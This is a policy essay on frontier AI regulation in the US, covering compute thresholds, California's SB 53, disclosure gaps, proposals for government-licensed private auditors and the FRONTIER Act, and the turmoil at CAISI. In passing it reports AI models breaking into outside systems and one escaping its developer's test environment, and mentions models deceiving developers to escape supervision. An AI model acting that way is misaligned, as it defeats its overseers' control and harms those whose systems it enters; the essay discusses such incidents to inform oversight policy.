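A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones at the same time. Suppose a dangerous model takes $10^{27}$ operations to train today, and the number needed falls by a factor of four each year. After about 20 months, training the same model would take fewer operations than the states' threshold of $10^{26}$, and the law would no longer cover it. Computing also gets cheaper. If $10^{26}$ operations cost $100 million today and the price falls by 30 percent a year, they will cost about $34 million in three years, and the law will start to cover companies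 whose models are nowhere near the frontier.

Legislators can update the number, but they would also have to say what counts towards it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the difficulties. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and the law would have to say whether the wasted computation counts. Companies use one model to produce training data for another. A future model might keep learning after its release, so its training would never end. States could answer these questions differently, and a model could be covered in one state but exempt in another. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but leaves most of the other questions open.

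For now, Ball and Ramakrishnan reject a trigger based on dangerous behaviour, though it might seem more direct, because nobody agrees on how to measure such behaviour and because the trigger would give companies a reason not to test for it. A company may prefer not to test whether its model deceives people if finding that it does would bring the company under regulation.

Some risks don't come from any single model, so rules that cover models one at a time miss them. A foreign government might steal an algorithm from a careless company and build its own system, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the company's safety software. A developer might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets without ever releasing it. It might also have a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model with that knowledge, which would be dangerous only if someone connected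 them. Requiring companies to report on everything they do might reveal these risks.

Applying disclosure rules to companies rather than individual models also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, since developers constantly adjust and combine their existing ones. A company could report regularly on any major new capability in the models it was training or using, and report separately when it made a decision likely to increase the danger.

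A rule about how AI is used can burden many businesses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, for example, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have had to write both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

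A company might try to escape an entity-based rule by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already know how to treat such firms as one, and with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities spread. In the example above, a rule for companies that spend $1 billion a year would still cover the original developer after two years, but not a small company that builds an equally dangerous model with a sixteenth of the computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer to this. They recommend heavy spending on defences, and warn that strict rules on who may own powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

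So their approach tracks the companies at the frontier better than it tracks the danger. This is a serious limit for Ball in particular, because his case for watching the frontier rests on how soon a capability becomes cheap enough for criminals. An entity-based law can give people warning of what is coming, but it can't do much about a model that anyone can afford to build.

SB 53 uses a compute threshold to decide who is a frontier developer, but then requires large developers to disclose how they handle security, governance and internal use, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. They had described such a mixture as a sensible intermediate step. The law still has gaps, because developers must publish transparency reports only for frontier models, and a small but capable model like o1-mini could be exempt even when a covered company makes it. The law also defines large developers by revenue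 instead of spending, so a laboratory that spent billions on research and sold nothing would have only the lighter duties. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

### Who checks the disclosures?

Much of what SB 53 requires was already common practice. The legal site Lawfare notes that Anthropic and a few others voluntarily published the kind of documents the law requires, so it matters most for laggards such as xAI. The law also makes voluntary promises enforceable, since a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty.

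Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger safety rules, calls SB 53 a good first step but thinks it would be badly inadequate as a federal law. Its main objection is that nobody systematically checks whether a company keeps its promises. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, employee tips and suspicion, and will probably act only in egregious cases. Newsom's own advisers had warned that transparency alone is insufficient, citing the tobacco companies, which misled the public for years about evidence they held. The advisers recommended a "trust but verify" approach, but the state adopted less of their advice on verification.

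The group also points out that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a company must promise. A developer could comply by truthfully writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If a commitment becomes inconvenient, the company can publish a new framework without it. If a company discovers that a model already in use poses a serious catastrophic risk, the law doesn't require it to reduce that risk. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because promising more exposes them to more legal risk.

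Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes a similar criticism by comparing AI with nuclear power. Governments developed inspections, verification and constant monitoring for nuclear power once the danger lay in knowledge as well as in physical objects, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe what they do.

Ball doubts that officials could write good minimum standards yet, and he and Ramakrishnan argue that the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. That is a fair reason to begin with disclosure, but it makes verification more important, because an unverified report may make officials more confident without making them better informed. Ball seems to accept this, since he was willing to trust the companies only if independent experts could check their claims. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in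 force, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that the country still had to "predominantly rely on faith in the frontier labs" for the automation of AI research to go well.

Publishing more would not entirely solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many important details about safety and security are legitimately secret, and that it takes an expert to interpret them. A company that described precisely how it guards its weights, for example, would be helping thieves. The paper proposes giving outside auditors deep access to the confidential material. But outsiders who already have some access complain that the companies control what they can say. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish.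 The essay, written just after months of work on a public account of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems, argues that it would be better for the companies to share all their research, because that would make it far easier to decide what the rules should be and enforce them.

That would also give rivals and foreign governments everything the companies know, so few market liberals are likely to support it. But the essay points out that under the narrower approach, outsiders can ask only about known dangers, so they are unlikely to learn about one that nobody has thought of.

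### Real bills and ideal ones

Peter Salib, a law professor who is himself sceptical of most AI regulation, criticises Ball and his allies on different grounds. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), which the Institute for Law & AI republished, he asks why people who think AI could kill thousands or millions, and who say they want targeted laws against that danger, keep opposing the targeted laws that legislators propose. His examples are Frazier on the RAISE Act, Ball on SB 1047, and an article that Ball wrote with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

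Salib says their criticisms apply to almost any law, though he doesn't claim they are false. Every statute contains some vague words, every enforcer has limited resources, and any given fine hurts a small company more than a large one. The two bills did better on these points than most. They covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training, barred private lawsuits, capped the penalties and let each company choose its own precautions. He argues that a critic who still wants to reject such a bill should be able to describe a better one and have some reason to think legislators will offer it. In June 2025 he saw little prospect of this in Congress, so he thought the realistic alternative to the RAISE Act was no law.

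Ball can meet the first of these demands. He and Kokotajlo described an alternative within weeks of the veto, and he later drafted sample statutory language with Ramakrishnan. Whether he meets the second is harder to judge, even in hindsight. A year after the veto, California passed SB 53, which Ball liked better, so opposing SB 1047 did not leave the state without a law, but he could not have known that would happen. Whether SB 53 is better also depends on what a person wanted from SB 1047, and anyone who wanted a duty of reasonable care didn't get it. In New York, too, the critics' demand for precision produced a clearer law that requires less, because legislators replaced "appropriate" safeguards with published frameworks instead of defining what was appropriate.

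Salib was also largely right in predicting that if one state enacted a good law, others would probably copy it. The critics feared a patchwork of conflicting state laws and wanted federal preemption, but New York and Illinois both copied California's main definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood shortly before final passage, defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law. The deadlines differ, but a company can meet all of them by keeping to the shortest. Filing separate statements and paying separate fees in different states is a nuisance, and audits add a real cost, but so far the three laws do not contradict one another. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic supported SB 53 early but would have preferred a federal law, while OpenAI and Meta gave it mild support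 and warned about a patchwork.

### What the disclosures have shown so far

The public can't yet see much of what SB 53 has produced. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and it will combine the reports and remove the names. The attorney general's summaries of whistleblower reports also begin in 2027. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never learn which company reported what. New York's first summary is due in 2028.

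In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by AI models. Neither company seems to have had to report them under SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody was killed or injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the known facts don't suggest that the models deceived their developers to escape supervision. The public learned about some of the year's most worrying AI behaviour because the companies chose to publish it.

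That speaks well of the two companies, but it shows a weakness in the law. Reports of near misses are among the most useful things a safety regulator can collect, because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. California's legislators had narrowed the definition of some incidents to those that cause harm. A market liberal can reasonably defend the change because it spares companies from reporting trivial events, but it also removes much of the early warning that is Ball's reason for watching the frontier. A better definition would include any case in which a model gets into an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt.

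Safety advocates have since asked for more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, proposes that developers be required to meet federal standards and submit to government examinations. They would also have to report on how far they had automated their own research, both quarterly and whenever there was a material change. Ball opposes the federal standards, but the quarterly reports are much closer to his 2024 idea that the public should hear about major capabilities while they are still in development. The reports would also cover automated research, where he says the country is relying on faith.

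## How would government-approved private auditors work?

A disclosure law does little good unless somebody checks what the companies disclose. In April 2025, five months before California passed SB 53, Ball proposed that private organisations write safety standards for AI developers and audit those developers, while government decided which organisations could do so. He made the proposal in the paper that makes his case for watching the frontier, and called the organisations private governance bodies. Fathom, where he was a fellow, calls them independent verification organisations (IVOs), a name members of Congress have since adopted.

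Much of the idea comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who argued in 2023 that governments should license private regulators and let them compete. They would require every company to choose a regulator, whereas Ball would make this optional.

### The scheme of April 2025

Ball's arrangement works like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
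2. Each body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer may apply to any of the bodies. If it meets the standards, the body certifies it and then audits it once a year.
4. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. (A tort is a wrongful act, such as negligence, for which the injured person can claim damages.)
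5. The body can withdraw the protection from a developer that stops complying.
6. The commission audits the bodies in turn, and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent.

In a federal version, officials such as the head of the White House science office would hold some seats on the commission. Congress and the president would fill the rest, preferably from outside government. Ball wants the commission to have strong powers over the private bodies but no general power to make rules. He would also limit the commission by statute to the harms tort law covers, mainly injury and loss of property. If legislators wanted the bodies to examine algorithmic bias too, they would have to give certified developers matching protection from civil rights suits.

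The private bodies would choose their own methods. Ball expects AI to change auditing, for example by writing tests automatically or monitoring a company continuously, and he wants several bodies so that they can try different approaches. One might specialise in open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed by anyone who downloads the models, and another in startups that build agents on other companies' models. States could adopt the scheme too, and because the bodies would work across state lines, a developer would not need a new audit in each state.

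A developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the protection. Certified developers would remain liable for accidents on their own premises, for breaking statutes such as consumer protection law, and for what happens when they use their own models. If a model escaped from its test environment and began to defraud people, the victims could sue. The protection would not cover the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, because the companies were running those models themselves.

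Ball offers this reward because he thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology on which everything else will depend. An electricity company is liable if its neglected power lines start a fire, but nobody sues it because a criminal used electricity. He also imagines a world in which people are still much like apes, and one of them finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. Ball thinks that if people want the water to stay on sale, the spring's owner should not be liable forever for everything that anyone does with that intelligence. The electricity comparison is slightly too favorable to AI developers, because a power company cannot refuse electricity only to burglars, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse many harmful requests and can monitor for the ones that get through.

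### An invented lawsuit

Suppose a lab called Larkspur sells an agent that handles letters and payments. A swindler overseas uses it to pose as a supplier of dental equipment and takes $60 million from 2,000 dental practices in a few days. The police can't reach the swindler, so the dentists sue Larkspur for negligence.

If Larkspur has no certificate, the dentists have to persuade a jury that the company could reasonably have foreseen the fraud and took too little care to prevent it. Their lawyer may read aloud from Larkspur's safety documents to show that it knew agents could be used this way. Ball worries that almost any misuse of a general-purpose intelligence is foreseeable by this test. No statute tells the jury what reasonable care means for such a product, so twelve people with no knowledge of AI might set the industry's first real standard. More probably the two sides would settle,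 as they do in most tort cases that a judge doesn't dismiss, and nobody would learn what the standard was. Ball cites an estimate that about half the money defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims. At that rate, the dentists would get about $30 million from a $60 million settlement.

If Larkspur is certified, it shows the judge its certificate and the judge dismisses the claim. A state attorney general could still bring a case under consumer protection law. The dentists could still win if they proved gross negligence, for instance by showing that Larkspur's managers had watched the agent send thousands of false invoices and done nothing. If the commission found that the certifying body had ignored obvious failings, it could revoke that body's licence, and every lab the body had certified, including Larkspur, would lose its protection. Ball doesn't say whether the labs would lose it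 for harm that had already happened, such as the harm to the dentists.

### What happens to deterrence?

In the second version of the story, the dentists will probably get nothing. Ball compares the tort system unfavourably with the federal programme for people injured by vaccines, which delivers an estimated 85 percent of its money to victims. But under that programme, injured people claim from a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, instead of suing the manufacturer. Ball's scheme also protects manufacturers but has no fund. One commentator has suggested requiring each certifying body to put up capital, which it would forfeit if it did its job badly and which could go to victims. That capital would serve in place of a fund, at least for harms of moderate size.

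A lab that can't be sued may also take less care. It has good reason to meet the certifying body's standard but no legal reason to do better, even where a further precaution would be cheap. Ball answers that fear of lawsuits was never a very good incentive. Courts award very different sums for similar injuries, and lawyers go after whichever defendant is richest. If a startup had built the fraudulent agent on Larkspur's model, the dentists would probably still concentrate on Larkspur. In the 1980s, he adds, American tort law became so unpredictable that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to find insurance at any price. This is a reasonable case against relying on juries to govern AI, but removing the threat altogether still has a downside, because even an erratic penalty makes a company think about what could go wrong.

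Ball allows for a compromise in which the protection stops at some level of harm, such as $500 million in damage or a certain number of deaths. Above that level, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise, or it could offer no protection at all. This would preserve developers' incentive to prevent the most serious harms. But it would also make certification less attractive, since labs presumably worry more about a $5 billion claim than about smaller ones.

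A related weakness is that the scheme is voluntary. Some people think tort law is a lighter and more effective way to reduce harm, and Ball wants to put this to "a kind of market test" by letting companies choose. The test would show which system companies prefer, but not which prevents more harm, because the people who might be harmed don't get to choose. The scheme also depends on labs fearing lawsuits, since few would join if they expected to win in court anyway. And the most careless lab, which has the most to hide from an auditor, could stay out.

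### Would auditors compete to be lenient?

If labs can choose their auditor, they may choose the one that asks for least. Ball's main safeguard is the collective penalty in the Larkspur story. A lab that signs up with a notoriously lax body risks losing its protection because of somebody else's mistake. Put as a formula, which Ball does not use, a lab should prefer the strict body when

$$\Delta r \times L > s$$

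where $\Delta r$ is the extra chance that the lax body loses its licence, $L$ is what the lab would lose with its protection, and $s$ is what it saves by choosing the lax body. If the lax body saves the lab $30 million a year and the protection is worth $400 million, the extra chance has to exceed 7.5 percentage points a year before the strict body is the better choice.

The size of $\Delta r$ depends on how many labs have chosen the lax body. If only one small lab has, the commission can easily close the body. If the body has certified four of the five leading labs, closing it would strip most of the industry of protection overnight, so officials would look hard for a reason not to, and the labs would know this. The safeguard is therefore weakest when nearly every lab has chosen the lax body, which is when the public would need it. Accounting has had this problem for years. Arthur Andersen's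 collapse in 2002, after the Enron scandal, left four firms to audit nearly all of America's largest companies, and no government would lightly close one of them.

Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt instrument, and says he designed it that way so the commission would use it only for serious misconduct. A legislature could add milder penalties, such as fines or a ban on new clients, which officials would be more willing to use.

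Evidence from other industries is mixed. Asked for an example of private supervisors who compete for business, Ball pointed to the Alternative Investment Market, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. To list there, a company must hire a nominated adviser, a private firm that confirms it meets the rules, monitors it and reports breaches to the exchange. These advisers compete for clients, as Ball's auditors would. He has also mentioned FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, but it has almost no competitors, so it is evidence for private regulation but not for competition among regulators. Credit-rating agencies are the obvious counterexample. The banks that issued mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that failed in 2007 and 2008. Investors in London's smaller companies also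 know they are taking a risk, whereas the people a badly audited AI lab might hurt have usually not agreed to one.

Auditors of AI labs would also have very few clients. An auditor with two clients would lose half its income if one left. And because most people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies that build it, the auditors' staff will have former colleagues, and sometimes shares, in the firms they inspect. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the auditors' boards and limiting the proportion of staff from industry. These rules wouldn't reduce the auditors' dependence on their clients' fees, though Ball thinks philanthropists might pay for some of the work.

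### The version of June 2026

Ball returned to the subject fourteen months later in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. By then the state laws required safety frameworks, and he had become more worried about what labs did with models they had not released. All the leading labs planned to devote much of their computing power to automated AI research. He asked how outsiders would know what the labs were doing internally, and thought no published document, however thorough, could be enough.

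He therefore proposed that outside experts check whether each of the biggest labs was following its own safety framework and examine how it governed recursive self-improvement. Government would approve these auditors, as it licenses accountants.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard the lab must meet | The private body's own | The lab's own safety framework, to begin with |
| Main concern | Misuse by customers | Whether labs keep their promises, and automated research |
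| Reason to take part | Protection from tort suits | A legal requirement, tort protection, government contracts or market pressure |
| Why have several bodies | So that they compete | So that each can specialise |

The first scheme centered on tort protection, which is only one option in the second. Government could make certification compulsory for the largest labs, or it could buy models only from certified ones. Ball also expects the market to give labs some incentive to get certified, since few banks or hospitals would want a model from a lab that had failed to get a certificate, and insurers might refuse to cover it. He thinks losing a certificate could be very expensive even if the law didn't require one.

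The last row of the table is a bigger change than it looks because it could end competition between auditors. Ball imagines one body for cyber risks, another for biology and a third for recursive self-improvement. If each subject has only one body, a lab can't shop around for a lenient one, but each body has a monopoly. Ball himself complained in 2025 that everyone who values competition forgets about it when the subject is regulation. Having several bodies for each subject would restore competition, but with so few labs there probably wouldn't be enough work for them all.

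### Why not a government agency?

Ball gives three main reasons for using private auditors. First, they can pay far more than the civil service and buy computing power quickly, while the law often prevents agencies from moving that fast. Second, they are more likely to invent new kinds of audit, which will be needed because a yearly accountant-style inspection won't keep up with a lab whose research runs day and night. Third, foreign governments might accept their findings. A European regulator may not want to rely on an American agency whose position changes with each president, but might trust a private body, which would spare American companies a second set of inspections.

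In 2025 Ball had been less sure that pay was an obstacle. He observed in a footnote that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people despite government salaries, so he left recruitment off his list of problems peculiar to government. By June 2026 the situation had changed, partly at the American institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Ball's June essay, senior officials had dismissed CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and much of its staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work. These events are good evidence that the administration mismanaged CAISI, but weaker evidence that government agencies can't do the job.

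The 2025 paper also argues that a neutral private body could help labs share the information they need about dangers and defences. Antitrust law makes labs nervous about sharing it directly, and they may not want to give it to a government that could use it against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had already started passing such information between labs. Ball doesn't repeat this argument in 2026, but it still seems relevant.

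Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, makes the best case for having the government do the audits itself. She compares auditing frontier labs with FedRAMP, the programme that checks whether cloud services are safe enough for federal agencies. FedRAMP relies on private assessors because there are too many services for officials to check, whereas there are only about five frontier labs. She argues that government inspectors could perhaps start sooner than a new private industry and would not be taking fees from the companies they inspected. They could also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, which the government is reluctant to give to anyone else.

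Khan accepts that experts are expensive, and that special hiring powers would help an agency recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap. She also expects government evaluators to come from the labs, so a public agency would need conflict-of-interest rules too. Her argument from numbers is strong for now, but it weakens if auditors have to watch each lab continuously, because the work then depends on how many models a lab runs internally and how often they change. Khan allows for this, and thinks a mix of public and private assessors would be reasonable. Ball wants the national security agencies to keep testing models for the threats they know most about. He and Khan differ mainly over who should do the routine inspection.

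### Marking their own homework

An auditor who checks a lab against its own framework can confirm only that the lab keeps its promises, so, like SB 53, these audits would be weak when a lab promises little. Ball calls this a legitimate criticism, but replies that nobody yet knows how to write a really good safety standard, that the labs are best placed to write a decent one, and that there isn't much time. He expects that after a few years inside the labs, the auditors would know enough to agree on good practice. Either they or a government agency could then write a common standard, and he has no preference between the two.

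Ball's original scheme avoided this problem because private bodies wrote the standards themselves, but they didn't know what to write either. Starting from the labs' frameworks gets audits going sooner, but it lets the companies decide what the audits cover. The audits' usefulness then depends largely on whether auditors may say publicly that a framework is too weak. If an auditor could certify that a lab had followed its framework and add that the framework was inadequate, customers and legislators would learn something useful even before anyone had agreed on a standard. Ball doesn't discuss this kind of report, but the bills in Congress come close to requiring it.

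### What legislators and companies have proposed

California was the first state to consider the idea. SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers could use their certificates as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage, and would lose that defence if they lost their certificates. The bill was close to Ball's first version of the idea. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, contains no such arrangement. The Illinois law of July 2026 requires annual audits but does not require the state to approve the auditors.

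On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan reproduces and annotates. Large developers would hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and with their own frameworks. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also carry out regular technical assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds, including their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI, which Ball was about to join, rejected the main incentive in his 2025 scheme by writing that liability law should not contain "blanket safe harbors". Khan points out that a court could still treat compliance as evidence that a company had been careful, and that OpenAI left open the important question of whether it should.

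The blueprint is even vaguer about what happens after a bad audit. Companies that break the rules would face "enforceable consequences", which OpenAI doesn't specify, and CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not stop its release. Khan also worries that Congress could override state laws with one vote before the audit system is ready. Hardly anyone is qualified to audit a frontier lab, and there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so the country might have no working rules while it waited for auditors and measurements. She adds that whoever designs the measurements will decide in practice what counts as dangerous, and that OpenAI wants CAISI to design them together with the companies.

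Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under the draft text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act*), a federally licensed IVO would audit whether a developer obeyed the law and assess whether the developer's framework and precautions were adequate. The second task goes beyond what Ball asked for, although he praised the draft as very close to his own proposal.

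According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the federal attorney general, and in some circumstances state attorneys general, could seek civil penalties from developers that broke the rules. Cases of imminent catastrophic risk would have to be reported to the authorities. The disclosure and audit provisions would expire after three years, which would limit the damage if legislators got them wrong.

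### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with four other members from both parties. One of the four, Erin Houchin, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that an advanced model had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

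The bill separates the two tasks that the draft had combined. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a "large" developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. Every year it must hire a third party to audit whether it follows its own framework, and publish the report with sensitive parts removed. This is roughly Ball's 2026 proposal, except that the auditor needs no licence. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed IVO, which can see unredacted records at any time and judges whether the company's precautions are good enough.

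A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to explain their methods, show their independence from the industry and disclose their sources of funding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the grounds on which an IVO must lose its licence, one of which improves on Ball's collective penalty. If models that an IVO verified turn out to be unsafe, it loses its licence unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report faults in writing. The act also has an unusual and sensible provision under which an IVO can lose its licence solely because technology has made its methods obsolete.

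The same text forbids a large developer to hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay the auditor for its services. Accounting firms usually work this way too, and have the same weakness of depending on the companies they audit for income. Khan recommends making companies change auditors regularly and having someone other than the company select them. The bill's sponsors instead ask the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the IVOs are still independent. The office could warn Congress that an auditor had lost its independence but could not replace it.

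The bill partly answers the complaint about homework, because the under secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Ball's doubts about officials' ability to write good standards apply more strongly to the test that IVOs would use, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a verifier expects a model to bring $500 billion in benefits and sees a 10 percent chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, so on a plain reading the model passes. Few people would call that acceptable, especially if one group received the benefits and another suffered the damage. A verifier could interpret the test more strictly, but would then be making the most important decision in the system.

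A developer that breaks its own framework or obstructs its IVO faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single breach lasting 90 days could therefore cost $90 million, whereas California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary may order the company to stop developing or using the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, with the possibility of renewal, and the company can challenge either. The bill does not offer protection from lawsuits in return for certification, because participation is compulsory and the sponsors did not need to reward it.

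Like SB 53, the bill also leaves out labs that spend heavily on research but sell almost nothing. A lab with less than $50 million in revenue would not need an audit or an assessment, even if it worked only on recursive self-improvement, the work Ball most wants auditors to see.

| Proposal | Who audits | Who approves the auditors | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, April 2025 | Private body that the lab chooses | Government commission | Loss of protection from tort suits |
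| OpenAI blueprint, June 2026 | Third party each year; separate technical assessors | CAISI, for the technical assessors | Unspecified penalties; no power to stop a release |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | IVO | Federal government | Civil penalties; referral if the risk is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Third party each year; also an IVO for the largest labs | Under Secretary of Commerce, for IVOs | Penalties of up to $1 million a day; possible order to stop |

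Anthropic has taken more than one position. In June 2026, as Khan notes, it proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. People who distrust regulators will like the role it gives the courts. But the draft drops licensing, which was the only check on lax auditors in Ball's original scheme, so in that respect it is further from his idea than the House bill is.

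OpenAI came to support the House bill, which one of its top executives endorsed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Support from the companies makes a law more likely to pass, but it should also make legislators check the independence rules carefully. Some safety advocates who had disliked the June draft also welcomed the July bill, but asked Congress to leave state laws in force until the federal system was ready. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress has not yet decided who is qualified to audit the leading companies, but they are due to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 under an agreement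 with the White House.

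## What should government itself be able to do?

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, point out in *Radical Optionality* that Ball's scheme for private auditors depends on a competent, well-funded public office to decide which auditors deserve a licence. That office will struggle to judge auditors if it doesn't understand the frontier models they audit. (Charlie Bullock is not Justin Bullock, who wrote with Hammond about free societies.)

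Hammond and Ball therefore want a government that regulates little but is good at testing models, getting information from their developers, using AI in its own work, and defending the country against engineered diseases and cyberattacks. The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), which Ball drafted while on staff there, calls for most of this.

### Testing models

A company that tests its own model may miss a danger or keep quiet about it. Some tests require secrets only the government holds, such as details of nuclear weapons. The plan gives much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. According to the House Science Committee (2026), Lutnick gave it six tasks, including unclassified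 tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, comparisons of American and foreign systems, and voluntary agreements with AI companies.

The plan's reasoning is close to Ball's. America leads in AI, so its adversaries will probably soon have models with similar risks. Under the plan, CAISI would test frontier models in partnership with their developers, look for backdoors in foreign models, and help other agencies run their own tests. Agencies would also prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

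Tests often don't show why a model behaves as it does. The plan concedes that developers frequently can't explain a particular output, which makes it risky to use AI where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems, and on making them harder to trick. Market liberals have few objections to this kind of spending. The free-market American Enterprise Institute's commentary *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) even listed interpretability among the areas that might need more federal involvement.

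CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) cites this work as evidence that CAISI's evaluation function works, but reports finding no public record of how agencies use the results. All three models are Chinese, so the public learned nothing from these reports about the American models that the AI Action Plan treats as the best warning of what is coming.

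Political appointees then disrupted the office. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, and removed him within days. According to Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the American coverage, sources told the *Washington Post* that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, would fill in.

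Accounts differ on what CAISI's staff could do in the meantime. The stop-work order that Ball mentioned in June was reportedly in force for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's Mythos model, and barred staff even from communicating with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* story from the same month, describes a narrower order, in which officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews but expected it to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and they may describe different weeks. The order to stop publishing is better supported, because members of Congress were asking about the missing reports by August.

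By November the office had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the White House had recently become informally involved in supervising it. Critics feared the White House would soften findings to please the industry, while others hoped being closer to the president would bring the office more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

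By Hammond's definition of state capacity, what happened to CAISI in 2026 was a failure of leadership that more money would not have prevented. The administration adopted a policy of expert testing, then removed the expert it had hired and silenced the testers.

### Making companies disclose

CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, so a company can withdraw. The Biden administration used a stronger tool, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and how they protected the models' weights from theft. The act gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence.

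Hammond defended Biden's order in his ninety-five theses. He thought the national security risks were real and that the Defense Department had unusual means of dealing with them. Some conservatives objected to the order's use of a defence law. The Commerce Department abandoned its detailed reporting rule after President Trump revoked the order.

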